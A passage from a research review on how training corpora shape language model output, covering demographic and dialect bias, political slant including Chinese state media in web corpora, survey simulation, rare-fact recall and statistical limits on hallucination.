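The corpus counts are also flawed. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate "white" as a racial term from its use in "white blood cells", which probably inflates the count for White people in medical text. A 250-token window also picks up many mentions of groups unrelated to the patients. When larger models depart from these counts, it may be because they have learned more precisely which words follow "patients are usually". This would be another case of context shift, in which better learning produces a worse match with the counts.

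Among models trained on other data, no ranking reached a τ above 0.35 with the real rates, and post-training didn't help. Every method of post-training applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 moved the English rankings towards women and away from Black people. Post-training also raised women's share in OLMo 7B and Olmo 3, though those results concerned work rather than illness. The rankings also varied with the language of the prompt. Llama and Mistral models ranked women first in Chinese and men first in French, while Qwen1.5 models favoured Asian people in Chinese and English but Black people in Spanish and French. A model evidently has many conditional distributions linking diseases to groups, rather than one fixed association, and different languages elicit different ones.

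Training on a specialised corpus doesn't make a model's biases easier to predict. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced a collection of 89 billion tokens of healthcare text and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web pages. The test measured how readily each model prescribed opioids to different patients. The healthcare models over-prescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and under-prescribed for the elderly. The web-trained models had different biases, and the biases also varied with the model's architecture.

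### Dialect

A corpus can also affect how well a model handles the way a group writes. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on reasoning problems written with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. All nine predicted the African American English versions less well. Their log loss was higher by an average of about 0.56 per token, so a typical token received a probability 43% lower.

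If the dialect is rare in the corpus, that alone would produce a gap, but a much smaller one than Yang measured. Suppose that 1% of comparable documents are in African American English and that a model has learned both varieties perfectly. Its loss on a document in the dialect is higher only until the context makes the dialect clear, and the extra loss over the whole document is at most −log 0.01, or 4.6. For a problem of 100 tokens, that is 0.046 per token, a twelfth of the gap Yang measured. Either the models have learned the dialect less well, as the earlier results on rare sentences would suggest, or it is inherently less predictable in writing, for instance because its spelling varies more. The choice of material may also exaggerate the gap, since few people write logic or programming problems in African American English. Everyday conversation would be a better test of what the models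 learned from their corpora.

The gap also appeared in performance. Accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower on the African American English versions than on the standard versions, while translating the standard versions or adding random typing errors lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might explain the drop because it breaks African American English into slightly more pieces per word. But when Yang had post-trained models read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

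Yang also compared gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that training on a given document would cause. If a model learned mainly from content, versions of one problem in two dialects should cause similar changes. Their average similarity was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while unrelated problems in standard English averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English text had about the same effect as changing its dialect (0.36). What a model learns from text in one dialect might therefore carry over poorly to another, but Yang trained no models, so couldn't test this.

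Post-training is unlikely to close the gap by itself. Yang tested ten reward models, which score answers during preference training, on the same problems and answers in both dialects. On average, eight of them scored the two versions slightly differently, tending to favour standard English for algorithms and African American English for planning. When given single words without context, the reward models scored words found only in the dialect texts higher than words found only in the standard ones. Training on such rewards would push a model in different directions on different tasks.

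## Political slant and the range of opinion

A corpus can favour one side of a political question and still contain every view on it. Its slant is the average position of the text, and its spread is the variety of positions around that average. A hundred articles about a tax, half strongly for it and half strongly against, have the same slant as a hundred neutral ones but a much larger spread. A model could reproduce a corpus's slant but lose its spread, or the reverse.

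Losing spread can also create slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, score a corpus's position on a policy as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 60% of them support it, the score is 0.2. A model that always gave the majority view would score 1, five times the slant of its corpus, even though it had learned the balance of opinion perfectly.

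### Left and right in training corpora

Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had two language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
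| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Well over 90% of each corpus is neutral, and the rest contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones.

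The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88. Most base models already showed the pattern.

This is good evidence that models pick up which causes their corpora favour, but it can't show whether they amplify the slant. If a model's scores were all double those of its corpus, the correlation would still be 1. The corpora also have very similar scores on the eight issues, so a model's scores would probably correlate almost as well with those of a corpus it never trained on. With only eight issues, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98.

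### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

To show that training text causes a model's slant, researchers need text whose origin they can trace and whose amount they can change, such as Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts with about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched for copies of this material in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, an open web corpus.

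They represented each document as a vector that counts its five-word sequences, and measured the overlap between documents a and b as

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If two documents are the same length and have no repeated sequences, a score of 0.2 means they share one sequence in five. One human coder judged that 85.6% of the pairs just above this threshold involved copying, and another judged that 94.8% did.

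About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site make up 0.04% of the corpus, so state-coordinated material is about 41 times as common. That ratio is somewhat inflated because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. Counting copies of Wikipedia text in the same way lowered the ratio to 12.

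The 1.64% is a share of documents rather than of text, and many of the matching pages contain only a passage of state media alongside other material. However, the two sources cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or influences. About 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove only a small part of the material.

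The training corpora of commercial models are secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised state-coordinated phrases. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were most distinctive of state-coordinated text, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation came close to the real ending. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often.

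Predictable wording doesn't explain why the models completed the state-coordinated phrases correctly. The researchers looked up how each phrase's opening continues in a sample of CulturaX and found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases, but for only 6.5% of the state-coordinated ones. The commercial models had almost certainly trained on the state-coordinated text, although memorisation doesn't show that the text changed the opinions in their output.

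### Adding state media to a model's training

The causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese text in its original corpus. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They matched the two news sets by broad topic, year and length. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, fine-tuned each copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from the original model, fine-tuned in the same way, and judge which was more favourable to the Chinese government.

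After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets raised the figure by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state media answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

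The shift was largest for questions in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, particularly Japanese, which shares many characters and therefore tokens with Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. It also probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. At no more than 512 tokens each, the 6,400 documents contain at most 3.3 million tokens, about one for every 600,000 in Llama 2's original corpus of 2 trillion. But the model was trained on them last, so no later documents could overwrite their effects. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that text seen late in training probably has more influence, as Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment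 also suggests.

Other features of the design probably also enlarge the effect. Llama 2 was trained on the added documents in one unbroken block, not mixed with trillions of unrelated tokens, and its earlier training data contained little Chinese text that could counteract them. The fine-tuning was also brief compared with commercial post-training, and the shift became smaller when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese.

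The comparison of the three sets is more reliable than the size of the shift. All three came equally late and in equal amounts, so recency can't explain why scripted news had the largest effect. The content of the documents must have made the difference, although the matching allowed some differences in subject matter.

### Differences between languages and countries

If state media affects commercial models in the same way, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine human raters couldn't tell which language each had come from. The raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of judgements about China and 52.8% of those about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers about China, the figures were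 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. For each country, the researchers asked about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language were to those in power, compared with the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the national one.

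These audits show that asking the same question in a different language changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China without any government involvement, and developers may post-train their models differently in different languages. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways that affect how much text they produce and what it contains. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, which rules out a general tendency to be positive in certain languages. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all of them.

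The models in the published audits are now obsolete, so the researchers have repeated the main tests on newer ones. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings hold and that GPT-5.5 shows the same relationship with press freedom. According to the replication page *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. The old and new figures are not fully comparable, however, because the researchers instructed only the new models to continue the text without comment. They scored both sets of answers with the new test's looser matching, which accepts a match anywhere in the answer.

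*Cross-National Audit*, the page on the country comparison, excludes questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the published study kept them. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If it refused the most sensitive ones, the remaining answers may misrepresent its slant.

### Slant from post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) point to a different source of slant in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, to seven pairs of base and post-trained models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question to cancel out preferences for a position or a word. Their score is the log-odds of choosing a given country, where 0 is neutral.

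The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 for China when questioned in English. After post-training it scored 2.91, equivalent to choosing China about 95% of the time. Post-training lowered the China scores of Western models and raised those of most Chinese ones, so six of the seven families moved in the direction that the developer's country would suggest. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

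The result for Qwen is hard to explain in any other way, but the general conclusion is too strong. Six matching directions out of seven could easily occur by chance (p = 0.125), and of the four Chinese models only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Not all the base models were as neutral as Qwen's. Among the six that Bladon and Bent describe as near neutral, the lowest score was −0.73, which means the model chose China only about a third of the time. Base models may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%.

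Some of Bladon and Bent's own figures also support Waight and colleagues. All seven base models favoured China more when questioned in Chinese than in English. The increases ranged from 0.06 to 0.32, excluding Mistral and GLM 4, whose base versions behaved oddly in this test. These shifts are small, but they appeared before any post-training, so they probably come from the corpus. In the post-trained models, the effect of Chinese prompts ranged from a rise of 2.64 to a fall of 0.99.

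Base and instruction-tuned models also differ on domestic politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models often took fairly neutral positions, while instruction-tuned models leaned further left on economic and cultural questions. This fits the composition of Olmo 3's data, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by less than two to one before post-training and by more than six to one in the example answers. It is also compatible with Ceron and colleagues' correlation, because a base model can rank eight policies in the same order as its corpus while leaning only weakly for or against each. Political slant also varies with the language of the prompt. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models leaned furthest left in English and gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and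 Romanian.

### Answering as a person and estimating a population

Researchers usually measure how much of the range of human opinion a model retains by giving it survey questions. They can have the model answer repeatedly, each time as a member of the public, and count the answers, or they can ask it once what percentage of the public would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the first task emulation and the second estimation, and argue that studies have reached conflicting conclusions because they confused the two.

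A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose that 70% of people support a policy. A model that always answers "support" when it speaks as a member of the public, but replies "70%" when asked for an estimate, has the right information about public opinion and produces none of its variety. To measure such errors, the researchers used the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

where hᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and mᵢ is the model's share. In the example, the estimate has an error of 0 and the simulated answers have an error of 0.3.

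Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. To emulate participants, a base model continued an interview transcript 100 times per question, while a post-trained model was instructed to answer as a participant. Another language model assigned each free-text answer to one of the survey's four options. The table gives the average error for the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

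| Model | Answering as a person, base | Answering as a person, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at answering as people, and two of the three post-trained models were better at estimating. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all, at 0.142.

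The base models' answers were still far from faithful. Their error was about the same as that of a distribution that gives each option 25%, which is 0.271. Chance doesn't explain most of this error, since even a perfect model would have an error of only roughly 0.07 with around 80 usable answers per question. The base models did better on the Wasserstein distance, which treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error than a distant one, and beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons. They therefore tended to put probability near the right answers without getting the exact shares right.

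The post-trained models gave more repetitive answers than the base models, an instance of mode collapse. Their answers to the same question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences, even though the researchers sampled these models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

### Differences between groups

The base models also understated the differences between groups, while the post-trained models exaggerated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the distance between the simulated answers of every pair of groups and divided it by the distance between the real groups' answers. The average ratio was 0.66 to 0.70 for the base models and 2.01 to 2.24 for the post-trained ones. If two groups of people differ by 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, simulated members of those groups would typically differ by about 14 points with a base model and over 40 with a post-trained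 one. The base models also reproduced more accurately which groups gave similar answers and which gave very different ones.

A base model would shrink every difference to 70% of its size if it gave the group's opinions in 70% of its answers and the general public's in the rest. It might do this because its only information about the group was one line of the interview, such as "I am a Democrat". The ratio probably understates the shrinkage, because with this number of answers even identical groups appear about 0.1 apart by chance.

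For the post-trained models, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant playing a member of the public filters every persona through its own. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes answers less varied. This alone could exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a difference of 20 points. Sharpening both distributions by the equivalent of a temperature of 0.5 changes these shares to 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points. If the model always gave each group's majority answer, the difference would be 100 points. But if both groups had the same majority, with support at 80% and 60% for example, always giving the majority answer would remove the difference. Comparing questions on which groups have the same majority with those on which they don't would help to separate the two explanations.

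The prompts may also have contributed. The post-trained models, unlike the base models, received an instruction to give "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which encourages a typical answer.

### When a conventional predictor also loses spread

Some loss of spread is normal for any method that predicts people's answers from a few facts about them. The variation in a population's answers has two parts:

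total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

A profile here is a combination of known characteristics, such as age, education and party. Even a method that works well leaves out the differences among people with the same profile if it gives them all the same answer.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) made this comparison for 340 Americans who took part in the 2022 General Social Survey. Three post-trained models predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines from six characteristics. An ordered logit model, a standard statistical method, predicted the answers from the same six. The table shows the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers. A value of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and lower values mean they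 are too concentrated.

| Predictor | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Ordered logit | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The conventional predictor also compressed the answers, so a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show a defect specific to language models. GPT-5.4-mini lost far more of the variation than the method required, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced too much variation on vaccine safety. Huang and Lee did not calculate confidence intervals for these ratios, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

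A model can also produce the right amount of variance but the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash came close to the right variance on vaccine safety but put 63% of people in a single category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. Its average error on the five-point scale was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which suggests that it exaggerated the difference between the parties. GPT-5.4-mini erred in the other direction and predicted that everyone would agree. The study didn't test base versions of these models, so it can't show which training step produced the errors.

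Prompts can recover some of the missing variety. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the distribution of opinion in 131 countries by having a model write several viewpoints for each demographic group and averaging the resulting answers. With four open models, this came closer to survey results than treating a country as one respondent. Asking the model to think through different viewpoints before answering made three of the four less accurate. Part of the gain may come from the sampling temperature. They calculated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 55/45 split into 88/12, so a single answer distribution has little spread and averaging many of them restores some.

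### The people who write online

These surveys all measure people, while a model learns from text. As with causes of death, a base model that matches its corpus can still differ from the public, and post-training can bring it closer to the public while moving it away from the corpus. Bladon and Bent cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models' answers to opinion surveys correlated with the demographic profile of people over-represented in web text. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the dates also differ, because the survey is from 2019 and the models' corpora run to 2024 or 2025.

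The spread of opinion may also differ between people and text. In Huang and Lee's survey, 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models predicted this answer for 0%, 5% and 1% of them. People without a strong view on vaccines probably write little about them, so a corpus may contain far fewer neutral opinions than the public holds. Huang and Lee may also have removed some neutral predictions by keeping only the most common of each model's ten answers for each person.

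A model's answers can therefore differ from a survey's because the corpus differs from the people surveyed, because the model differs from the corpus, or both. Researchers could separate these two gaps by classifying the positions expressed in a corpus on each survey question, as Ceron and colleagues did for eight broad policies, and comparing the results with both the survey and a base model's answers. The finding that group differences shrink to 70% would be a good one to test this way. Democrats and Republicans who write online may be further apart than those who answer surveys. If so, the base models shrink the differences in their corpora even more than the survey comparison suggests.

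## Facts that the data states rarely

A model's accuracy on a fact depends heavily on how often its training data repeats that fact, so models reproduce rare facts less reliably even when the training text is entirely correct. Frequency matching does not predict this. If a corpus gives someone's birthday once and never contradicts it, the correct date has a share of 100% in that context. A model that matched frequencies would therefore give this date almost every time, just as it would if the corpus repeated it a thousand times.

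### The first measurements

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a program to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document of several training corpora. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had around 10 such documents, and over 55% when it had around 10,000.

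The counts of relevant documents are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample that the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. People who could read a relevant passage did best on the rarest questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. The retrained model did much worse on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the earlier accuracy.

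Biderman and colleagues used the Pythia models to study when this dependence appears. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the corpus mentioned a fact after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models hardly showed the pattern, and those with under a billion parameters answered poorly even about facts the corpus mentioned often.

### Newer work on open corpora

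Newer models also answer more accurately when their training data states a fact more often. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts how many documents in the FineWeb-Edu corpus support each answer, then tests nanochat, a small open model trained on that corpus. It reports that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for those with 1–5. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia-12B's accuracy rises both with how often its training corpus mentions a person or thing and with how often the corpus uses the particular name in the question.

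Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

recall = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·log M + b·log f + c)))

where M is the number of parameters, f is how much of the training data concerns the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Size can therefore compensate for rarity. If a topic is ten times rarer, a model needs 10^(b/a) times as many parameters to recall it equally well. Size and frequency explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families.

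Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy on questions about rare facts against the logarithm of model size, and calculated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. If accuracy instead follows an S-shaped curve, and the tested models were on the lower part where it is still getting steeper, a straight line would greatly overestimate the size required. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

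*LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, finds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears may also matter. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Each exposure slightly raised the probability the model assigned to a fact, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

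*MemoReason* (2026) reports no clear effect of name frequency. The experiment replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much less accurately an Olmo 3 model answered questions about them. The model didn't lose more accuracy on documents with more common names (r = −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). But this analysis averages over all the names in a document, and the model had the document in front of it, so the result is weak evidence about recall from memory.

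A correct answer also doesn't prove that the corpus contained the fact. In *LUMOS* (2026), an OLMo 2 model scored 70–76% on questions about facts in its training data and about 33% on questions about events after its release.

### Competition for capacity

A model has a limited number of parameters, and training uses them where they reduce the loss most. A birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, to store. A model that hasn't stored it and spreads its probability evenly over the year incurs 8.5 bits of loss each time the date comes up. If the date comes up k times during training, storing it saves 8.5k bits of loss, or k bits for each bit of capacity used. This ratio depends on how often the fact occurs, not on its length.

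Suppose that one more bit of capacity devoted to ordinary web text would save 50 bits of loss over a training run, and that each bit used to store a birthday saves one bit of loss every time the birthday appears. If a specialised source states each of its birthdays 40 times, none is worth storing, but at 60 times they all become worth storing together. As the model stores them, the remaining capacity for web text becomes more valuable, so the model may stop before it has stored the whole source. A small increase in frequency can still take the model from knowing almost none of the source to knowing most of it.

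Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. They tested the idea by mixing synthetic biographies into web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies until they made up more than 30% of the mixture. In a separate test, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the mixture fixed and used a larger model.

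Longer training didn't remove the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, the model still knew almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. In the calculation above, training ten times longer raises the 40 occurrences to 400, but it also raises the saving from web text from 50 bits to 500, so learning web text still saves more than learning the biographies.

The threshold falls as models grow. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^−α, the reduction in loss from one more bit of capacity falls as M^−(α+1), and so does the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing. With α at 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the capacity would store facts that are 20 times rarer. Gu and colleagues also found a power law of this kind on PopQA, a set of questions about real people and things, using popularity as a stand-in for frequency.

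Developers can therefore increase the number of facts a model learns by removing some facts from its training data. If they keep half the biographies but leave the source's share of the mixture unchanged, each remaining biography appears twice as often and may cross the threshold. Rewriting facts in fewer words also makes room for more repetitions. Both methods worked in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

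Facts in real sources vary widely in frequency and would cross the threshold at different points, so accuracy on the whole source would rise more gradually than in these experiments. Averaging over many separate thresholds could produce Smith and colleagues' smooth curve, although they attribute it to how strong a fact's signal is relative to noise inside the model.

### Low-quality text and source labels

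Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models can store by training them on synthetic biographies whose information content could be calculated. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

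Few facts in a real corpus appear under such favourable conditions. To imitate low-quality web text, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The table compares the resulting models' peak capacity for useful facts with that of models trained for 100 exposures without junk.

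| Other seven-eighths of the training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | 5% |
| Junk | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk, with a label on useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Junk, with a label on useful text | 300 | 100% |
| The same 1,000 biographies, endlessly reworded | 100 | 100% |

A biography contains about 48 bits besides the name. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store just under 2 million biographies after 100 exposures to each if the training data contained no junk, but fewer than 100,000 after the same number of exposures if it did.

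The junk contained almost nothing the model could learn, and extra training recovered most of the loss, so junk seems to slow learning rather than permanently occupy capacity. This differs somewhat from the competition that Gu and colleagues describe, in which the web text contained patterns worth learning and extra training didn't help the model learn the biographies.

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful document. The model learned from training alone that text after this token was worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using a page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in the same way. This would be easy because web crawls already record where each page came from. Their experiment shows a large benefit, but it used small models and synthetic facts, with useful text and junk perfectly separated, whereas real domain names separate the two less reliably.

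Models also learn a repeated fact better when its wording varies. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li found a strong correlation between the diversity of the training text and a model's ability to answer questions about it. When each biography appeared in only one wording, models could complete the original sentences but answered almost no questions about the people in them. A model may therefore learn less from documents copied across the web than their number suggests.

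### Why a calibrated model must make some errors

A model with unlimited capacity would still make some factual errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from rules, from arbitrary facts, which it can know only if it has seen them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the 1977 publication of the novel *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, since no rule implies the date.

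Their argument starts from the estimate N₁/N, which LeBrun and colleagues applied to rare sentences. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern someone whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. A model that predicts text well has to assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. But it can't tell which of them are true, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person. Nearly all the statements it generates from that 20% will therefore be false.

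Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration.

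Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million concern people who appear once. The other 80 million concern 4 million better-known people, with 20 statements each. Then s is 0.2, 2/E is 2/364 or 0.005, and the third term is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must get at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so this minimum is close to the lowest achievable rate. With only a million statements and the same s, the minimum drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero.

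The share s counts statements rather than people, so it is 20% in this example even though 83% of the people appear only once. The errors concern people who don't appear at all, and the number of people who appear once only serves to estimate how often these absent people will come up. A model with enough capacity can memorise the people who appear once. The rate applies to questions asked in the same proportions as in the corpus. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors, which is another case of context shift.

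A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Its miscalibration, δ, is measured on the answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E, and is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text. If the model gave only birthdays it knew and otherwise said "I don't know", such answers would make up 100% of its output but only 80% of real text. Then δ would be 0.2, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would disappear. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration because log loss rewards calibration.

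### How much the limit explains

The proof assumes that the training data has no errors, that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, and that the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the options. Errors in the corpus would only make the model less accurate. The last assumption, however, can make the limit too pessimistic, because real facts are often partly predictable. A name may suggest a nationality, for example, and a model that learns such patterns will guess better than chance.

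The original version of the proof also needs an assumption of this kind. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts may be much more probable than others, the guarantee weakens as the corpus grows, until it guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and give a separate result for the weaker assumption. That result is informative only when false statements vastly outnumber both the true ones and the training documents.

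A bigger limitation is that the result gives only a minimum error rate. Actual rates can be far higher, and most of the errors people notice may have another cause. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its corpus. They expect most scholarly references to be in this group, because publishers, indexes and researchers all list them. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Consistent with that, Smith and colleagues found that larger models recalled references better. Kandpal and colleagues also found that BLOOM got over 40% of questions wrong even when its corpus had about 10,000 relevant documents.

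Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They made a model miscalibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it produced fewer false statements, as the formula predicts.

### What post-training and search change

Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior because it doesn't have to preserve calibration. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B were both much less well calibrated after post-training.

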